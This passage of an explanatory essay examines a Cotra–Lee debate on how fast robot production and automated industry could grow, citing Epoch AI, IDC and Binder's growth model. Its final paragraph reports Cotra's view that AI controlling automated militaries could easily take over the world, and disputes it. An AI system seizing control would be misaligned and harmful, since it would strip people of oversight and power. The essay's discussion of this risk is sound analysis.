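General-purpose models are also getting better at controlling robots. In tests by Anthropic, the combined score for controlling several kinds of robot rose from 0.115 for Claude Opus 4 to 0.389 for Claude Mythos Preview. A chat model with no robotics training could sometimes pick up a plate and set it on a stove. But these models couldn't control a humanoid without separately trained software to manage its movements.

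Even the "long horizon" tasks on Holson's next list, frying an egg and taking out the rubbish, take a person no more than five minutes, according to Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won't catch up*. Installing a machine in a chip factory takes far longer, and a mistake could ruin expensive equipment.

#### Durability and repair

Lee's more serious objection concerns cost and wear. A human body can work for decades, but a robot that needs a new elbow motor every week isn't much use, however good its software is. Lee compares humanoids with Starship's delivery robots, which are little more than boxes on wheels. They worked well when he saw them six years earlier, and he expected them to spread quickly. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere, perhaps because of maintenance costs and low profit margins.

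The number of robots available depends on how long they last. Factories making 10 million a year would eventually have 100 million in use if each lasted ten years, but fewer than 200,000 if each broke after a week and nobody repaired it. Figure's robots loaded 90,000 parts at BMW, but that total doesn't establish their durability because it doesn't show how often people had to repair the robots.

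#### How fast robot production could grow

Cotra asked whether it would be right to extrapolate once good robots existed and production was doubling every year. Lee agreed that manufacturing costs fall predictably as output grows, but expected that going from a working prototype to 100 million or a billion affordable, easily repaired robots would take 10 to 20 years.

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), an Epoch AI report, estimates how quickly factories could increase robot production if, at the end of 2027, robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. The last two columns give annual production rates the world might reach by the end of 2030.

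| Type | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time | Looks achievable | Higher but plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months | 2–5 million | 8–15 million |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years | 100–200 million | 300–500 million |

The first delay would be building new factories, which takes 6–9 months in China with unlimited funding and two years or more in most Western countries. The next constraint would be the supply of the scarcest parts, precision reducers, which are gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. A fairly simple humanoid needs six of one type, and the world makes about 3 million of these a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids. More dexterous hands would need many more gears. Tesla's target of 20,000 Optimus robots a week is about a million a year, so Tesla would need a much larger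 supply of gears or a design that used fewer.

Production during the Second World War suggests that such expansions are possible. American output of fighter planes had been growing 1.25-fold a year, but wartime demand raised that to 2.8-fold as car factories switched to military production. Denain and Rivière leave out the possibility that robots would help build robots, which could make later growth even faster.

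Market forecasts are much lower because they don't assume a sudden leap in ability. In April, IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecast more than 510,000 humanoids a year by 2030, and by October IDC had raised this to 750,000. TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* cites another firm's forecast of 500,000. Marco Wang of Interact Analysis expects about 700,000 a year for real work only by 2035.

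Epoch AI's figures allow a comparison between Cotra's date and Lee's. If humanoid production reaches 7.5 million a year three years after robots become good enough, and then doubles every year, factories will have made 10 million robots about four years after that point, 100 million after six and a half, and a billion after nine and a half. These totals ignore wear and earlier production. This pace is faster than Lee expects, but not by decades.

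For AI to be self-sufficient by early 2036, good enough robots would have to exist by about 2032 if 10 million are enough, or by late 2029 if it takes 100 million. Lee's median forecast is 50 years away, so even if scaling up takes 20 years, 30 are left for inventing a good enough robot and automating the last tasks. So most of the disagreement is about how long those two steps will take rather than how fast factories can grow.

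#### Tacit knowledge

Lee suggests that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. 潮新闻 gives a similar example from the chemical industry, where experienced workers can tell what is going on from a machine's vibration or noise.

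Cotra replies that companies will already have trained AI on this knowledge, because automating the work is profitable. She adds that AI may become good enough at reading, experimenting and learning from mistakes to work out what it hasn't been taught, even if it does the job badly at first.

Lee wondered why automating a chip factory would be so profitable if its workers didn't limit its output. Cotra answered that the main gain would come from building more factories. AI companies are already straining the capacity of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, and Collier added that American factories struggle to find trained staff. Lee agreed that more factories would be profitable, but suspected that the difficulty of passing on expertise was holding back expansion.

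If so, companies have a strong incentive to capture that expertise, which supports Cotra's first reply. They would have to do it before the experts leave. An AI can't learn what a vibration means from sensor readings unless the records also show what a skilled worker did about it and whether that helped.

#### The last few tasks

Lee expects cheap, specialised machines to do 95–99% of many jobs while a person does the rest, such as carrying parts to a robot or fixing it. For most tasks, a simpler robot with a human helper already costs less than a humanoid. He doubts that machines will quickly take over the last few per cent, because of what happened with self-driving cars. Ten years ago, software from the robotaxi company Waymo handled about 99% of situations correctly, but predicting when it would reach 99.99% proved very hard.

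Cotra thinks a large AI population might need millions of robots but only thousands of people. Lee thinks it would need far more people because the tasks left for them are spread around the world. If a mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of its work, that person has to be in Chile. Lee accepts that AI could direct people through cameras and earpieces at least a decade before robots could replace them, but he expects such a society to need tens of millions of people.

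#### What would change their minds

Cotra wants to see graphs of how quickly robotic hands are improving and how many humanoid robots factories are making. If general-purpose robotics stagnated over the next few years, she would expect the robot route to self-sufficiency to take longer. She also wants someone to map the whole AI supply chain, count the people it needs and track whether that number falls.

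Lee would watch the number of humanoid robots, their abilities, and especially their cost and ease of repair. A rapid rise in their number would count against his view even if the robots weren't very good. Progress in specialised machines would impress him less than it would Cotra, because he expects those machines to keep needing human helpers.

IDC estimates that manufacturers shipped close to 25,000 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026, compared with 18,500 in all of 2025. The share going into real work rose from about 16% to 30%, so about 7,500 went into real work in those six months, compared with about 3,000 in all of 2025. By Lee's test, this is some evidence for an earlier date.

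It is still weak evidence, because most of the robots went to laboratories, schools and exhibitions. Reuters' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026), which uses a narrower count, reports that carmakers' trials usually involve a few robots or a few dozen per plant. The research firm Gartner expects fewer than 20 companies to put humanoids into production use in factories or supply chains through 2028. Neither total measures how long the robots last, which matters most to Lee.

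Cotra's forecast depends on more than robots, because she thinks superintelligent AI might also invent tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee doubts that even very intelligent AI could develop such technology quickly. The number of humanoid robots shipped wouldn't help settle that disagreement.

### How fast an automated industry could grow

*When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) distinguishes ordinary market growth from growth in which robots reproduce their own production chain, because the number of robots can rise even if robots can't make more robots. The number of humanoids would have to grow by 73.5% a year to match the human population by 2050, but people could build all of them. A much smaller number of robots might run a complete production chain without human help.

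*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates how fast such a chain could grow. Binder uses US government tables from 2017 that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others and what equipment it owns. He assumes that robots and chips replace human labour and that the economy reinvests everything it makes, then calculates the fastest rate at which all the industries could expand together. In this model, output doubles about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays.

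Today's economy grows far more slowly than an automated one could, because people consume about four-fifths of its output and many additional factories would have no workers. An automated economy could build its own workers. If it could double its capacity each year by reinvesting all its output, it would grow by 50% a year by reinvesting half, and would then double about every 20 months.

Growth would start more slowly because hardly any of the necessary robots exist. Binder estimates that total output would take several years to double even if AI could do all human cognitive work today. Electricity generation would take about four years to double the first time and two years the second. Mining makes up only about 1% of output, so even a large rise in mineral costs would have little effect. Replacing fossil fuels with solar, nuclear power and batteries would lengthen the doubling time to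 nearly two years.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from Forethought, suggests that the number of robots could double within months if each earned the money to buy another. In Binder's example, a $30,000 robot that replaces $30-an-hour labour around the clock pays for itself in six weeks. A single buyer can double its robots this quickly because other firms already have the factories, mines and power plants that supply them, but a whole economy takes longer because it has to double those as well.

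The fastest estimates depend on new technology. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss a case for doubling times of about a week. They expect AI to direct human labour at first, then machines to reproduce themselves, and eventually manufacturing to work by placing individual atoms. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points to duckweed, a floating plant that can double its mass in less than two days, as evidence that fast reproduction is physically possible. The comparison is a reason not to treat a one-year doubling time as a physical limit, but it provides little evidence about factories like today's, because duckweed doesn't have to make computer chips.

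Binder's calculation assumes that machines can do all the work, so it can't settle the dispute with Lee. It does show that growth can be very fast even if people still have to do a few tasks. If they have to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 can move to it, and output can grow 20-fold before labour runs short. That takes a little over four years if output doubles every year.

This assumes that the workers can learn the remaining tasks and move to where the work is, which Lee's Chilean mine gives some reason to doubt. Even so, AI production could grow to 20 times today's level and still fall short of adequacy, because output would drop to zero if the people left.

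### Whether production supremacy extends to every physical contest

Cotra claims that production supremacy would extend to practically any physical goal because the AI supply chain needs such a variety of skills. But machines could reach production supremacy by avoiding tasks they do badly. For example, chip factories need protective clothing because people work in them. An AI supply chain without people might need no sewing, so it could reach supremacy while its robots were still bad at handling fabric. People might then still be useful if the goal were to make as many shirts as possible.

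Whether AI that can make chips could also make shirts depends partly on how it reached supremacy. If it learned new physical skills from very little data, as Cotra expects, it could probably learn to sew soon after someone set the contest. If engineers had instead built thousands of specialised machines and redesigned every factory around them, its success at making chips would be much weaker evidence that it could make shirts. Lee suggests that cheap robots with poor hands could do most tasks if machines had bigger knobs.

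Some goals necessarily involve people, such as having a hundred humans live on Mars for a year. The word "practically" allows for such exceptions.

Cotra's claim is strongest for contests that depend on industrial output, such as generating energy, mining ore or fighting a long war. If a country's automated industry doubles every year, a two-year lead lets it make four times as much as its rival. The country could make up for poor performance at a few tasks by building more machines.

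But Cotra also says that every country would by then rely on a fully automated military, and that AI could easily take over the world if it wanted to. This requires governments to have given AI control of their weapons, which doesn't follow from production supremacy. A government could automate its arms factories and keep people in command, though it might lose battles to an opponent whose weapons could act without human orders.
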